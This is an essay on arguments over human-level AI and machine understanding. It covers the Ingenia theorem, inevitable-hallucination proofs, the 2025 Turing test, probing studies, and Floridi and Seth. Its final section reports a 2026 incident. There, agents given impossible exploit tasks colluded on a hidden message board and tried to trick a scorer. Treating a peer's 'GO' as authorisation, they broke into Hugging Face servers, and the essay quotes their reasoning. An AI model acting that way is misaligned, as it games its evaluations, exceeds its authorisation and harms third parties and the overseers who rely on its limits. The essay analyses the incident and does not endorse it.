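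van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, ask how hard the search would be. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so they agree that a program with human abilities is possible in principle. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

In one thought experiment, an engineer called Dr. Ingenia wants to make a human-like program by learning from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She can take as many examples as she likes from a distribution that gives the probability of each pair. She must find a program within a set length limit that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance would.

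Suppose there are 1,000 possible actions and 10 of them are appropriate in each situation. A program that picked at random would be right 1 per cent of the time, and hers must do a little better. How much better can depend on *n*, the number of bits it takes to describe a situation. For example, an advantage of 1/*n*² is enough, which is one in a million if *n* is 1,000. She doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is not negligible in the same sense.

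She has other advantages over real engineers. Her examples contain no mistakes, she may use any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and she knows that a suitable program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless prove that her problem is intractable, a result they call the Ingenia Theorem. As situations become more complicated, the time or the number of examples she needs soon becomes astronomical.

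### How the proof works

The proof relies on an earlier result about a different problem, which the paper calls Perfect-vs-Chance. You are given examples, each a string of bits with a one-bit label, and must decide which of two cases holds. Either some short, fast program predicts the label perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

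This sounds easy, because the two cases are so far apart. But suppose the labels come from a short program that uses a secret key, as in a good cipher. Anyone with the key can predict every label, while to anyone without it the labels look like coin tosses. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable. The proof of the Ingenia Theorem then goes:

1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast method that solves her problem.
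2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each string as a "situation" and its label as the "behaviour", and give these examples to her method.
3. Run the method several times, and test each program it produces on fresh examples.
4. If the best program does noticeably better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that none does.
5. These answers will almost always be right. If a perfect program exists, her method will very probably find something better than chance, and if none exists, there is nothing better than chance to find.
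6. So her method would give a fast way of solving Perfect-vs-Chance. There is no such way, so she has no such method.

The claim that the problem is intractable rests on an unproved assumption. Van Rooij and colleagues describe the problem as NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would yield fast methods for a huge family of problems whose answers are easy to check, including the patternless jigsaws. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Because the procedure above uses random sampling, the conclusion also requires that methods using chance cannot solve the problem quickly either. Both assumptions are reasonable, and the argument's error lies elsewhere.

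Van Rooij and colleagues say that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and that existing systems are "decoys", which seem human only until someone tests them properly. They think the same applies to single abilities such as language or reasoning. They argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help either, because if engineers could efficiently make the pieces and put them together, they would have solved the whole problem efficiently.

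If this applied literally to actual machines, they could not match human behaviour even slightly better than chance. But phone keyboards predict the next word of a message far better than chance, and language models do better still.

### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traced the problem to the distribution of examples. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce Dr. Ingenia's problem with examples of human behaviour, but step 2 of the proof gives her method examples from any distribution that a computer can produce efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour might well fail on ciphers. If so, step 5 no longer follows, because the method may fail to find any program even when a perfect one exists.

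He shows the effect by applying the proof to other tasks. The proof uses no facts about people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. The same steps would then show that no machine can learn to label these photographs, although neural networks have done so since 2012. They would also show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which is trivial to learn.

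Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can work if Dr. Ingenia must be able to learn from any distribution. But it is then a worst-case result, showing only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Human behaviour has only one actual distribution, and it is highly structured. For example, chess players nearly always make legal moves, and people writing English mostly produce recognisable words.

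The same objection applies to the claim that Dr. Ingenia's advantages make her task easier than any real engineer's. Her perfect data does help, but having to cope with every possible distribution may make her task far harder, so the theorem doesn't establish a minimum difficulty for the real task.

Learning methods also have built-in preferences for some patterns over others, which Guerzhoy calls inductive biases. The networks that first did well on ImageNet are designed, roughly, to detect a feature wherever it appears in a picture. This makes photographs much easier to learn but would not help with ciphers. Nobody knows whether engineers will find biases that do the same for human behaviour, but the theorem does not rule them out.

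Van Rooij and colleagues suggest that human behaviour might be as varied as the proof requires, because a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any algorithm, including a cipher. Guerzhoy replies that it is far from obvious that people do carry out arbitrary algorithms. If the examples include the person's written working, they may become much easier to learn from. If they leave out the cipher's secret key, nobody could learn to predict the results, so a failure to do so would be of little interest.

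This defence has a further difficulty. People who use a cipher have usually been given instructions, and a computer can follow those too. In the theorem's hard cases, the learner must discover a hidden rule from its results alone, which people are also bad at. If the theorem showed that a machine could not learn to behave like a person, it would be hard to see how a child could. One could answer that evolution has given children the right biases, but then engineers might give a machine the right biases as well.

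Guerzhoy shows that the theorem leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable, and that anyone who wants to repair the theorem must first describe human behaviour mathematically.

### Errors that no language model can avoid

Other researchers have used Turing's style of proof to argue that language models must sometimes state falsehoods, or "hallucinate". Xu and colleagues published such a proof in 2024. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger version of the proof, then argues that it has little practical importance.

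They count as a language model any program that takes a piece of text and always eventually produces another. So the result covers every design and every amount of training. The proof constructs a set of right answers that defeats all of these programs:

1. Every program is a finite text, so one can put all the language models in an endless numbered list. Do the same with all possible questions.
2. For question 1, choose as the right answer some text that model 1 does not give.
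3. For question 2, choose a text that neither model 1 nor model 2 gives. Continue in the same way, so that the right answer to each question differs from what every model up to that number gives.
4. There is always a text left to choose, because there are infinitely many texts and only finitely many models to avoid at each step.
5. So model 1 is wrong about every question, model 2 about every question from the second onwards, and so on. Every model in the list is wrong about infinitely many questions.

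The "right answers" here need not be true. If question 1 asks for the capital of France and model 1 says Paris, then Paris counts as wrong. The theorem is another worst-case result, showing only that there is some set of right answers that no model can match. It also gives no reason to think machines are worse than people. If we assume, as an idealisation, that every living person would give a definite answer to every question, we could add them all to the list and choose right answers that no person would match either.

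Some real questions resemble the constructed ones. Because of the halting theorem, any model that always answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a program stops will be wrong about infinitely many programs. But a model can avoid these mistakes by saying that it doesn't know, if that counts as an acceptable answer. Suzuki and colleagues allow for this in a similar case, where the correct answer to a question in set theory is that the usual axioms cannot settle it.

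Their main reply is that infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. Suppose that half of all questions asked are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three words long, and so on. There are infinitely many possible questions longer than 20 words, but only about one in a million questions asked is that long. A model that got all of those wrong and everything else right would be wrong about infinitely many questions, but would rarely give a wrong answer.

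Suzuki and colleagues then prove that, for any set of right answers and any mix of questions, enough correct training examples will make the chance of an error arbitrarily small. Both theorems hold for the same models because the first concerns how many questions a model gets wrong and the second concerns how often people ask those questions.

Suzuki and colleagues prove this with a method that works much like Block's lookup table and is no more practical. Their "Rote Memorizer" stores every question in its training data with an answer, and returns a blank reply to anything else. The number of examples it may need grows exponentially with the length of the questions. They also prove that no method could avoid this kind of growth without assuming something about language.

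They use the method, which they do not recommend, to show that when a real model makes too many mistakes, the cause must be its data or its training, not the theorem about inevitable errors. They succeed, but their own theorem does not show that anyone will ever get errors down to a particular rate with data that people could collect.

It also assumes that future questions come from the same mix as the training examples, which Landgrebe and Smith deny. Rare errors can still matter. A model that is wrong once in a million times will make 1,000 mistakes a day if people ask it a billion questions a day, and someone who wants it to fail can look for the questions it gets wrong.

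### What a successful proof would need

Shieber's calculation about lookup tables is a good example of a proof of practical implausibility. He was able to fix the task, the machine's design and the available resources because a lookup table is a single, simple design. A similar proof for human-level AI would have to cover every design that engineers might try, or show why they could never try any it left out.

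They would also need to choose a standard that people meet. A proof that no machine can predict an open environment perfectly, or answer every possible question correctly, does not distinguish machines from people, who cannot do these things either. And they would need to consider situations that people face, since ciphers and specially constructed questions show little about ordinary work.

Even then, a result about how fast the required resources grow with the size of the task would not be enough. Human beings have brains of a fixed size and lives of a fixed length, and a task that is intractable in general can still be feasible at that scale. The proof would therefore need figures for the time, energy and data required at human scale, to compare with what people could ever provide.

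Finally, the proof must not rule out things that already exist. Guerzhoy refuted one argument by showing that it would make image recognition impossible. Brains are a similar test for any argument about intelligence, because they are physical systems that already do what the argument would rule out. A successful proof would have to identify something that evolution and childhood provide and engineers never could.

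Nobody is close to meeting these requirements. Computer scientists have not even proved that NP-hard problems have no fast method, and nobody has a mathematical description of human behaviour. A description exact enough for a proof might be very useful to engineers trying to build the machine.

Rapaport holds that only a logical or mathematical argument could show that some part of human thought is uncomputable, but people can have good grounds for calling something practically implausible without a proof. For example, nobody needs a proof to doubt that anyone will build Dennett's bridge across the Atlantic. People who make the same kind of case against human-level AI have to rely on evidence about costs, incentives and the progress of actual machines, and must be ready to change their minds when that evidence changes.

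## What language models showed about competence and understanding, 2020 to 2026

Floridi's bet about the Loebner Prize concerned the progress of actual machines. On 16 July 2013 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said that many people in AI expected a computer to pass the Turing test within five years. Floridi promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal in that time. No program did, and in 2022 he wrote that there was still no sign of a real winner.

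He never thought that winning would prove a machine intelligent. He compared the Turing test to a driving test, since someone who fails is not a safe driver, but someone who passes may still be unsafe. But he treated the programs' failures as a sign that AI was getting no closer, and a program passed less than three years after his 2022 remark.

### Feet in a shoe

In 2020 OpenAI gave some researchers early access to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Floridi and Chiriatti tried it and described the results in *GPT-3*, a commentary published that year. They began by noting that only some questions have answers that show whether a person or a machine produced them. Like Floridi's clean dishes, the answer to "What is the capital of France?" does not show this. They thought "How many feet can you fit in a shoe?" was a good question for telling people from machines, because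 answering it takes an understanding of shoes and perhaps some experience of wearing them.

GPT-3 did badly when researchers tested it. When they asked it about feet and shoes, it produced irrelevant scraps of text. It correctly solved *x* + 4 = 10, but for *x* + 40000 = 100000 it gave 50000 instead of 60000. When they asked what it thought about black people, it made racist remarks. They concluded that GPT-3 was about as intelligent and conscious as "an old typewriter".

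These were rough tests, because GPT-3 continued whatever text a user typed, and a bare question could be the start of a quiz, a joke or a list of other questions, each of which would continue differently. The subtraction error is better evidence, because a program with a general method for subtraction would not fail when someone added a few zeros.

Floridi and Chiriatti were also impressed. GPT-3 continued a Jane Austen novel and, in Italian, a sonnet by Dante, and they thought it wrote better than many people. They expected programs like it to produce cheap text in enormous quantities, which soon happened. They accepted that machines might one day answer the question about shoes as well as people do, but said this would not make them intelligent. They also called any suggestion that GPT-3 was the beginning of a general form of AI "uninformed science fiction". Later models have tested this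 claim about where the method would lead.

### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a program trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They defined meaning as the connection between words and the things outside language that a speaker uses them to convey.

Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting patterns, and eventually it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and starts sending the replies itself.

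The octopus manages small talk well. When the remaining correspondent describes a catapult for coconuts, it can get away with replying that it sounds like a great idea. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with only a few sticks. The octopus does not know what bears or sticks are, so it cannot invent a way to use the sticks against the bear. Bender and Koller thought the deception would fail at this point.

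Current chatbots give sensible answers to the bear question. They have an advantage over the octopus, which had overheard only two people, because their training text includes a great deal about bears. Bender and Koller had considered the reply that more text would solve the problem, and rejected it, arguing that people can always describe a new situation. But models handle many new situations well, so the story was a poor guide to what programs trained mostly on text could do.

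The claim about meaning does not depend on the octopus getting caught. If meaning is a connection to things outside language, then an octopus that gave perfect advice about bears would still not know what the word "bear" refers to. The argument then becomes much like Searle's, and no conversation could refute it. It applies less clearly to recent models, since developers train many of them on pictures as well as text. Searle would say that a picture only gives a computer more symbols, as he said of the robot's camera.

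*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) uses one of Floridi's approaches to examine the same problem, which philosophers call symbol grounding, and concludes that language models circumvent it rather than solve it. They act as an interface between their users and a vast store of human writing. Similarly, the octopus could have saved the islander without knowing what a bear was, if people who knew about bears had discussed enough bear attacks over the cable.

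### The Turing test of 2025

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used the three-party form that Turing described. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. This is harder for the program than a one-on-one conversation, because the interrogator can compare it directly with a real person. The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 paid volunteers recruited through the website Prolific.

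Jones and Bergen tested three language models and ELIZA, a 1960s program. They told the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human and gave them background information, such as recent news. They also told some of the models to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the program as the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

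| Program | Persona? | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | No | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | No | 17 | 25 | 21 |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the humans did. Turing had predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. By that standard a program needs to win only 30 per cent of its games, which GPT-4.5 did even without the persona. But ELIZA came within seven points of that threshold, so 50 per cent seems a fairer standard.

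The persona may have helped by making GPT-4.5's short or vague replies seem natural, much as ELIZA's role as a psychiatrist did for its constant questions. But if evasion were enough, ELIZA would have done better. The conversations were also far too long for a lookup table to cover, so GPT-4.5 must have had some method of producing its replies.

The interrogators did not question the witnesses very hard. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested the witnesses' knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The typical game had eight messages. Interrogators who said something bizarre, or tried a known trick such as telling the witness to ignore its instructions, were right more often. An expert with an hour might well have identified GPT-4.5 as a machine.

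Interrogators were also more accurate when they chose the witness who didn't know something that any AI could answer. To pass the test, a language model therefore has to withhold much of the information it could give. In the earlier Loebner Prize contests, judges caught programs because they could answer too little. Because a machine can now fail by answering too much, the test measures how closely it resembles a person, which by 2025 was no longer a good measure of what it could do.

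### The claim that human-level intelligence has arrived

In February 2026 the journal *Nature* published a comment by four academics in philosophy, computer science and linguistics. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered yes. (The other two were David Danks and Leon Bergen, who is not the Bergen who ran the Turing test.) Their argument goes roughly like this:

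1. People have general intelligence.
2. No single person is good at everything, and people make mistakes. So general intelligence requires competence in many fields, with reasonable depth in them, but not perfection.
3. The best language models have that much breadth and depth.
4. So they have general intelligence.

The evidence for the third step includes the Turing test of 2025 and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. In July 2025 experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of its six problems, enough for a gold medal. The models had the same time as the contestants, two sessions of four and a half hours, and wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. The contest's markers graded the Google model's proofs, while OpenAI had former medallists grade its model's. The problems were new, so the models could not have memorised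 the solutions. Both failed on the sixth problem, which a few contestants solved. Chen and colleagues add that models have since helped leading mathematicians prove theorems and have generated scientific hypotheses that experiments then supported.

Five years earlier GPT-3 could not work out what to add to 40,000 to make 100,000. The later models are also language models, though their training has changed a good deal. So Floridi and Chiriatti were wrong to dismiss the idea that GPT-3 might be the beginning of something much more general.

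Chen and colleagues complain about sceptical hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" and always predict failure just beyond what machines can do. This fairly describes some sceptics, including those who chose one task after another as the mark of real thought. It only partly fits Floridi, who had said since at least 2020 that passing the Turing test would not be enough. But he had also treated machines' failures as informative, so he can't fairly ignore their successes.

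The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from general intelligence to artificial general intelligence, which most people take to mean something more ambitious. An ordinary twelve-year-old has general intelligence, but a machine with the same abilities could not do most office jobs. The difference between the two phrases may also explain why experts seemed to disagree so sharply. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 per cent of the researchers who answered thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Those researchers could consistently have agreed that existing models were generally intelligent in the more modest sense.

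Salvaggio (2026) objects in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that the claim relies on functionalism, the theory that whether a system has a mind depends on what it does, not what it is made of. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, a 2026 letter to *Nature*, makes a similar objection. These critics are right that a list of achievements does not establish intelligence if the word means having a mind. But if it means being able to do things, achievements such as proving theorems are direct evidence of it, whether or not functionalism is true.

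A more practical difficulty is that the list consists of models' best results. Human-level AI would have to do as well as people across most intellectual tasks, and a program can win a gold medal in mathematics and still be unreliable at things most adults can do. When a person does very well in an exam, we usually infer that they can do easier things too, but that inference may not be safe for a machine.

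### Defining a concept and using it

Exams work on people because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to catch the mistake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of questions a keystone if no person could answer them all correctly while misunderstanding the concept. If a language model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, it may pass the keystone questions and still get the concept wrong. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

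In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem in this scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme. It was then asked whether the words rhymed, and correctly said no.

To find out how common this is, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. They were then asked to use the concepts they had defined correctly, by judging whether something was an example, producing an example, or editing one. They failed 40 per cent of the production tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. Failure rates differed widely between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23 per cent of the production tasks and Qwen2-VL failed 62 per cent.

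The paper reports a rate of 55 per cent for judging examples, but the models' actual error rate was about 27 per cent. The researchers doubled the error rate because tossing a coin would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, and they wanted guessing to give a rate of 100 per cent.

Mancoridis and colleagues treat a correct definition as a keystone, so they assume that a person who can define a concept can also use it. Many teachers would disagree, since plenty of students can recite the definition of a Shakespearean sonnet but could not write one. People who can explain the sunk cost fallacy may still miss it in a stranger's account of a family quarrel. The rhyme example is more convincing than the percentages, because it is hard to imagine a person who explains a rhyme scheme, immediately breaks it, and can hear that the words don't rhyme.

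These results show that the models of early 2025 had less understanding, in the sense of reliable use, than the definitions they gave suggested. All seven models have since had stronger successors, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The method is still useful because it checks whether a model that passes an exam can do what the exam is supposed to predict. The rhyme example also bears on inner organisation, since it suggests that the part of the model that produced the explanation had little influence on the part that wrote the poem.

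### Looking for a board inside the model

Other researchers have tested inner organisation directly. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from games of Othello, without giving it the rules or any information about a board. Othello players place black and white discs on a board and turn over the discs they trap. The model learned to continue the lists with moves that were almost always legal.

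It might have done this by picking up patterns in the lists, or it might have kept track of the board. The researchers went about finding out as follows:

1. They recorded the numbers inside the model as it processed a game.
2. They trained a separate small program, called a probe, to work out from these numbers whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was right about nearly every square.
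3. They then altered the numbers inside the model so that the probe reported a slightly different board, for example with one disc turned over.
4. The model's next moves were mostly legal on the altered board and not on the original one.

The last step matters because a probe can find information that a model contains but never uses. Here, changing the information changed the model's moves, so the model was using it.

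This experiment resembles the octopus story. The model received only a string of symbols, and from them it built something that works like a map of the board. So a program trained on form alone can develop an internal structure that matches the world the symbols describe. But the model had no connection to a real board and no way to learn that people play Othello for fun, so Bender and Koller could say that it had not learned what the moves mean.

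In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found something similar in ordinary language models. A simple formula could estimate a place's latitude and longitude from the numbers inside a model when it processed the place's name. The formula also worked for places they had not used to fit it.

But a model's internal map can be badly wrong even when its answers are good. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. It gave valid directions nearly every time, but the map those directions implied included streets that do not exist, some of which would have had to pass over other streets. The model failed much more often when the researchers forced it to make an occasional detour, though a taxi driver who knows the city has little trouble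 with a closed road.

If understanding depends on inner organisation, language models have some understanding. How much varies with the subject, and nobody can tell from good answers alone. None of these experiments provides evidence about conscious understanding, since a chess program also keeps track of a board and few people take that as a sign of consciousness.

### Acting without understanding

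Floridi thinks language models support his view. In an article about ChatGPT, he argued that these models process text with extraordinary success although they have no intelligence or understanding (Floridi, 2023). He said they had separated agency from intelligence, meaning that a system can now act successfully without being intelligent. He also listed weaknesses, including false statements and trouble with elementary logic and simple mathematics.

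By 2026 Floridi no longer relied on the models' weaknesses. In October, according to Adnkronos' *Floridi sull'AI*, he said that the facts had already settled how intelligent AI would become. He used the phrase *agere sine intelligere*, to act without understanding, and expected the next systems to be better still while understanding nothing. For him, the open question was who would control the electricity, chips and data centres. Tiempo Antena's *Luciano Floridi cuestiona el término inteligencia artificial y desmonta el relato apocalíptico* (2026) reports that in a November interview about his new book he called AI amazing but not intelligent. He described the theory of an AI apocalypse as a sum of disinformation, propaganda, vested interests and greed.

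Floridi argues that solving problems does not require understanding, because language models solve problems and do not understand anything. The facts since 2020 strongly support the first premise but do not establish the second, which Chen and colleagues might dispute. Floridi still compares AI to a dishwasher, as in TPI's *Qual è la morale dell’Intelligenza artificiale*, and everyone agrees that a dishwasher understands nothing. This is much less obvious for a program that can explain what it is doing, answer questions about it and apply it to a new case. In 2020 Floridi himself thought that only something with understanding could yet answer the question about feet and shoes.

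He could reply that by understanding he means something more than all of these abilities. Floridi and colleagues record him as saying in his 2025 interview that Searle's criticism still stands, and that people who credit AI with understanding are like people who see faces in clouds. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) takes a similar view of reasoning. It describes language models as statistical at their core and only appearing to do what a doctor does in making a diagnosis, which is to infer the best explanation. But a model that learned statistically can still have learned a method, as the small network that added numbers by rotation did. Showing that a model only appears to reason this way requires looking at what it is doing in the particular case.

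Others reject Floridi's description for different reasons. Maud van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, denies that language models lack intelligence and also questions whether they are agents, since an agent should be something that things can be "up to". Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models*, also deny that a chatbot is an autonomous agent and compare it to a library that talks. Floridi's standard for agency is low. A system must interact with its surroundings, do some things without outside prompting, and adapt, but it need not have intentions. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it makes "agency without intelligence" less surprising than it sounds, because a thermostat that learns when you get up would qualify.

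### Seth on life and consciousness

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, an essay that won a prize in 2025, the neuroscientist Anil Seth gives better reasons to doubt that computers will have minds. He accepts that AI systems are arguably already intelligent in some ways. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals by flexible means, whereas a being is conscious if it feels like something to be that being. He thinks people confuse the two, especially when a machine uses language. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is built rather like a language model, but nobody he knows of has called it conscious.

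Seth argues against the assumption that the right computation is enough for consciousness. He points out that a computer's program is separate from its hardware, so the same program can run on many machines, but he finds no such separation in brains. Some neurons, for example, apparently fire to clear their own metabolic waste.

Seth uses this example against an argument of David Chalmers. In Chalmers's thought experiment, surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with silicon chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. Your behavior would stay the same throughout, and it is hard to believe that your consciousness would disappear along the way, so it seems that silicon could support consciousness. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks that conscious AI already exists, has also used the argument. Seth answers that no chip could replace a neuron perfectly,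 because it would need a metabolism.

It is not clear that it would. Neighbouring neurons receive a cell's signals, not its waste, so the chip would only have to send the same signals at the same moments, which it might do by calculating when a living cell would have fired. That could be extremely difficult, but the thought experiment only concerns what is possible in principle. The replacement may not have to be perfect either, since people lose neurons throughout their lives and remain conscious.

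Seth also argues that some systems work without computing anything. Old steam engines had a governor, a pair of heavy balls that swung outwards as the engine sped up and closed a valve to control its speed, without solving any equations. He thinks that whatever makes brains conscious may be more like the governor than like an algorithm. But a digital controller can regulate an engine just as well. A computer could therefore provide consciousness by another method if consciousness is like regulation, but could only simulate it if it is like steam, and nobody knows which comparison is right.

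Seth suggests that consciousness depends on being alive. A brain's main job is to keep its body alive, which it does by predicting and regulating things like heart rate and blood oxygen. Seth thinks that moods and emotions are how this regulation feels from the inside, and that the regulation may be inseparable from the chemistry of living cells. He admits that he has no conclusive argument for this, but notes that everything most people now agree is conscious is also alive. That is some evidence, but everything that could play chess was also alive until people built machines that could play it in the twentieth century.

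Finally, he repeats Searle's point about simulation, which is a useful warning to people who hope to live forever by uploading their minds. But it doesn't show that consciousness is not a kind of computation.

Seth concludes that consciousness is very unlikely to arrive simply because AI gets smarter, and may well be impossible on today's silicon-based digital computers. He does not rule out artificial consciousness on other hardware, and he is more worried about lab-grown clumps of human brain tissue. He says his is a minority view and that anyone who claims to know for sure what a conscious machine would or would not require is going too far.

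### What is left of "utterly implausible"

If Floridi's sentence is a forecast about human-level AI, the evidence now counts against it. Whether machines have already reached that level depends on how much reliability one demands, and Chen and colleagues demand less than many people would. But programs can now pass for people in conversation, win medals in mathematics and help with research, all with variants of a single method. Progress may stop before they match people at most intellectual tasks, but the chance that they will is no longer as remote as that of a teapot orbiting the Sun.

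The claim about minds depends on what understanding requires. Exams and the Turing test measure reliable use, and probes measure inner organisation. If either is enough for understanding, machines that understand at least some things already exist. If understanding also requires conscious grasp, the results since 2020 have hardly changed the odds of machine understanding. They remove one of Floridi's reasons for pessimism, that machines kept failing, but Seth's doubts never depended on such failures.

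The success of language models has made it harder to tell whether a machine feels anything. In 1980 a program that talked fluently about its own feelings would have been startling, because no programmer could have written all its lines. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, became convinced that his company's chatbot LaMDA had feelings, and Google dismissed him for breaching confidentiality. But language models learn from an enormous amount of text in which people describe their feelings, and they would probably produce similar descriptions whether or not they felt anything. A model's claim to have feelings, or to lack them, is therefore weak evidence.

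## Harm done by AI agents, and what each side concludes from it

A chatbot's claim to have feelings is only text, but by 2026 companies were also running language models as agents. A program carries out the model's commands on a computer, feeds the results back to it, and repeats this for hours or days. In two cases that year, OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' computers although nobody had told them to.

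### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to obtain a secret string called a flag. The instructions ruled out any other method. OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than it uses for the public, to find out what the models could do.

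Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported on what happened next after six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The company published its own account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day. Together they give this sequence:

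1. Some of the tasks were impossible, because the known flaw could not lead to the flag. ExploitGym's creators put the share at 30 to 40 per cent. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.
2. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. But on 8 July one of them found that it could leave messages on a server that supplied them all with software, and it asked for help. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files.
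3. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But some had read the ExploitGym research paper, and inferred from it that a scoring program would check their records and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They began looking for ways to trick the scorer.
4. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login details that people had left exposed on the internet. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and the agents were searching it mainly for clues about the scorer. The next day they used flaws that nobody had known about to get into its servers, and about 700 agents joined in.
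5. They ran commands on dozens of servers and obtained some private data before Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

The agents were trying to defeat a check that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test graded only the flag, so they could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated days earlier.

OpenAI described these as "dangerous actions that no human directed". That is true of the attack, but people had told the agents to break into software, given them impossible tasks, and let some of them run for days. OpenAI had a monitoring program that reads its models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. The company estimates that the program would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. One of its teams had noticed agents leaving each other messages in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in July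 did not know how important this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI wrote that the incident should never have happened.

### Whether the agents understood what they were doing

Much of this can be explained without referring to understanding. Developers train a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, and if cheating earns the reward, training strengthens the cheating too. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs for the main model involved, agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed their testing systems, and that the training had reinforced this. When such a model has an impossible task and plenty of time, it will keep trying less and less suitable methods. The 198 tasks, out of 898, that OpenAI's models had never solved made up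 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

But some agents risked their own scores to help others, running experiments on themselves that were likely to make them fail so that the others could learn how the scoring worked. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run early, then agreed after others urged it to. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messages grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together, and that training may also explain this helpfulness. So saying that the agents were pursuing an objective is a little too simple, because training had given them several habits and nobody had foreseen how these would combine.

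If reliable use is the standard for understanding, the agents understood a good deal, including what they were not supposed to do. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Clearer instructions would not have helped, because these agents could already state the rule they were breaking.

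In other cases the agents' understanding did fail. One agent stopped because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems. A second agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. Anyone who understands what permission is would know that the second agent could not give it, because it had no authority over those systems either.

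There is less evidence about the agents' inner organisation, because Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model themselves. The agents evidently worked from a detailed but partly wrong picture of the test. The incident provides almost no evidence about consciousness, even though one agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the message board.

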